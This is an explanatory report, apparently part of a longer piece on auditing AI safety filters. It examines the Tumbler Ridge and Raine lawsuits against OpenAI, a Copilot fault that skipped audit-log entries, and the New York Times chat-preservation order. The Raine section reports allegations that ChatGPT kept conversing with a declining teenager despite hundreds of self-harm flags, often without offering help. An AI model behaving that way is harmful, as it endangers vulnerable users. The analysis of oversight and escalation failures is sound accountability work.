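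The dispute is over what the reviewers recommended. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues in its filing. OpenAI responded with a short statement calling the attack an unspeakable tragedy and promising to keep working with governments and law enforcement. By November, families, survivors, the province and the school district had filed 41 lawsuits. The plaintiffs also say that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm, according to McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting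 lawsuits*. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that some safety staff wanted the police alerted. No court has tested any of these allegations.

If OpenAI's account is right, the reviewers applied the rule as written and the rule was too narrow, which an auditor would call a fault in the control's design. If the plaintiffs' account is right, the reviewers found a credible threat and their managers overruled them, which is a failure in the control's operation. The remedies differ, because a better-worded rule does not help if managers can set aside its result without giving a reason. A case record from June 2025 would probably show which account is right if it included the version of the referral rule, each reviewer's recommendation, and the name of the person who made the final decision. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI kept such a record.

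The shooter also had a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to find people who return after a ban, but O'Leary concedes that the company discovered this account only after the police had released the shooter's name. It then gave the account to the police. The journalist Mark Follman, who has read much of the chat history, asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. In September, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that the company had not answered. The missed link between the accounts is a detection failure. If the filter also flagged conversations on the second account and nobody acted, there was a second escalation failure as well.

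OpenAI has since loosened its referral rule. O'Leary writes that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The new criteria let OpenAI refer a user who may pose an imminent risk of violence, even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing. OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

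One successful rerun of a known case is modest evidence for a new rule, since the people who wrote the rule already knew how the case turned out. The letter gives no figures for how many accounts the old rule referred or how many more the new one would. OpenAI had begun changing the protocol some months before the letter. A company that relaxes such a rule could recheck accounts it had already banned, but the letter does not mention any such review.

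OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. According to McIntyre, the company answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. OpenAI had also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs countered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California.

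Canadian law gives AI companies little guidance on when to call the police. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, blames Parliament for never setting clear rules on what these companies must do when their systems detect danger. The B.C. government (2026) has asked for national standards with clear reporting thresholds. In the EU, Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services to promptly tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is unclear whether this covers private chatbot conversations.

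Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient," the German broadcaster DW reported.

OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat history and then asked the court to keep it sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of it released on 8 December, withholding only conversations about making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. A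 company can use encryption and access rules to limit which employees can read flagged conversations, but a court can still order their release.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's systems raised a growing number of flags as he declined, while the conversations continued.

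Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes unusually specific figures from the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Fortune (2025) also gives the figure of 377, but both outlets were reporting on the same lawsuit, so their agreement confirms only what the parents allege. A court would still need OpenAI's records to confirm the figures.

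The complaint alleges that OpenAI tracked the conversations "in real-time". That timing is crucial to the case because a flag raised in March 2025 was a warning that OpenAI could have acted on, while a score calculated in August only shows what a filter could have detected. Anyone with a copy of an old conversation could run it through OpenAI's free moderation service today and get scores much like those from the time. Timestamps from OpenAI's logs, with the version of the classifier, would distinguish the original flags from scores calculated later.

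If the scores are right, the outcome also depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less and would have passed under the invented bank's thresholds. About 158 would have gone to a person, and 23 would have been blocked. Blocking would also have been a poor response, because a teenager who writes about suicide and receives an error message loses the conversation without getting any help. The type of reply therefore matters as much as the score.

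The number of flags also rose over time. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, from a group that campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, says that flags increased tenfold and that ChatGPT did not disengage. A filter that scores each message separately cannot respond to such a trend, so somebody has to add a rule that counts flags, for example one that alerts a trained person after ten self-harm flags in a week. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* describes the decline as a predictable pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the family, also says that no meaningful intervention followed the flags.

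The parents also claim, according to Courthouse News, that an image Adam sent on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, although ChatGPT had months of earlier conversation to put it in context. The claim is plausible if the filter judged the image alone, because a photograph that may otherwise look harmless can be alarming when the sender has written about suicide for months.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 court reply, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also cited his own statements that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT.

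Both sides' numbers could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still make matters worse in other replies. According to Fortune's summary of the allegations, this chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The defence also matters for California's yearly counts of crisis referrals, because if an operator counts every referral message, a single user in Adam's position would add more than a hundred to the total.

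OpenAI handled threats to others differently from self-harm. In an August 2025 blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, the company wrote that it sends conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who may involve the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This choice is defensible because a police visit can be dangerous for a person in crisis, but it means that self-harm flags needed to go to someone else, such as a parent or a trained counsellor. OpenAI announced parental controls only after the lawsuit.

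### File access that left no entry

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's documents and emails. When it reads a file, Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record the access and the user it was for. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without creating a log entry for the access. He published the finding in August as *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*.

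No filter flagged anything in this case, and reviewers had nothing to read. According to Korman, Microsoft classed the fault as "important" and fixed it in mid-August. The company told him it did not plan to notify customers or give the fault a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track known weaknesses. It reasoned that customers had nothing to install because the fix reached them automatically. Korman later added that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the problem about a year earlier.

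Microsoft's reasoning does not work for an audit log, because the repair cannot restore entries that the software never wrote. It makes sense for most other software faults, where a customer with the repaired version is safe. Suppose a hospital investigated in June 2025 whether a departing employee had read patients' files, found no access in the log and closed the case. An empty result from those months proves little, but without a notice from Microsoft the investigators would have had no reason to look again.

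Only a second source, such as the file store's own count of documents opened, could have exposed the gap. Korman's finding shows that such gaps occurred, but not how many real file accesses went unrecorded or whether anyone exploited the fault before he reported it.

### Chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's replies for copied articles, but OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

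The Times and the other publishers feared that the deletions were destroying evidence, and argued that people who use a chatbot to read articles without paying are especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments to users who had no part in the dispute. It appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June. The order did not cover OpenAI's enterprise and education customers, or business customers whose contracts provide that OpenAI stores nothing.

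OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it, but the company had to keep much of what it had already saved. OpenAI then wanted to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, which the other side opposed. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

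Whether this was a retention failure depends on whether the publishers' or the users' interests come first. To the publishers, OpenAI's ordinary deletion schedule was destroying evidence until the court stopped it. A user who deleted a conversation about a divorce in June 2025 would object that OpenAI kept it. OpenAI seems to have followed its published schedule and then the court's order, so neither complaint shows that it broke its own rules.

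The case shows that the invented bank should describe its deletion schedule to customers as a default, not a guarantee. Its engineers also need a way to suspend deletion for only part of the data. Otherwise, an order about one customer's complaint will make the bank keep a million other requests a month. The case exempted customers with a no-storage contract. A company that has never stored the text cannot be ordered to preserve old copies, but it also cannot use them to defend itself.

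### Where the failures occurred

| Event | Kind of failure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DSA database: inconsistent automation figures, no field for accounts | Recording | Researchers found it in the public data |
| Tumbler Ridge: no referral of the first account | Escalation | OpenAI confirms the fact and has apologised; the reason is in dispute |
| Tumbler Ridge: second account | Detection | OpenAI confirms that it found the account only after the attack |
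| Raine: 377 flagged messages | Escalation | The parents allege it; OpenAI says the chatbot urged him to seek help |
| Raine: image scored at 0% | Detection | The parents allege it |
| Copilot: missing entries for file access | Recording | Korman reported it; Microsoft repaired it |
| New York Times: deleted chats | Retention | The court ordered preservation; the parties disagree on whether deletion or preservation was the wrong |

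In the two cases that involve deaths, the most serious charge concerns what happened after the filter flagged something. In Tumbler Ridge the software flagged the first account, and according to Adam Raine's parents, it flagged his messages hundreds of times. A better guard model would have changed little if the company's rule for involving a person had stayed the same. This is a good reason for auditors to spend as much time on what happens after a flag as on recall.

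None of the four disputes depends on a claim that someone secretly edited a log. This may be partly because successful forgeries go undetected and so don't lead to lawsuits. Still, a company that can afford only one improvement should probably record who decided what rather than build a more elaborate hash chain.

### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

Four public cases can't establish how often filters fail, and neither could forty, because a failure becomes a public case only if it causes serious harm or an expert happens to notice it, and somebody then has the means to pursue it. False alarms are especially under-represented, since a filter that wrongly blocks a thousand people asking about debt irritates them but hardly ever leads to a lawsuit.

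The missing figure is the denominator, the total number of accounts banned or referred. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot company bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content and two of those users later attack someone. If the company refers all of them, the police receive both attackers' names along with 19,998 others. If it refers only the 200 most alarming accounts and these include one of the attackers, 199 people get a police visit for nothing and one attack still follows a decision not to refer. The public would learn about that attack in great detail and probably never hear about the 199 visits. Without the totals, nobody can say whether referring only 200 accounts was unreasonable, even if the one case makes it look scandalous.

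OpenAI could supply some of them. O'Leary promised in the letter that the company would be transparent about its reports to law enforcement. To be useful, its disclosures would have to include how many accounts the automated system flagged, how many a person reviewed, and how many the company banned and referred, all for the same period and under a stated version of the rule. Otherwise they will have the same problem as the platforms' figures on automation.

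Harms that filters prevented are even harder to count. If OpenAI had called the police in June 2025 and no shooting had followed, nobody could have known whether the call prevented one. Nor can anyone be sure that a call would have saved eight lives, because that depends on what the police would have found and what the law would have let them do. For common harms, a company can compare similar groups of users under different thresholds, or compare the weeks before and after a change. The bank could do this for unsuitable mortgage advice within a few months. Mass shootings are so rare that no company could use such a comparison to tell whether its referral rule prevents them.
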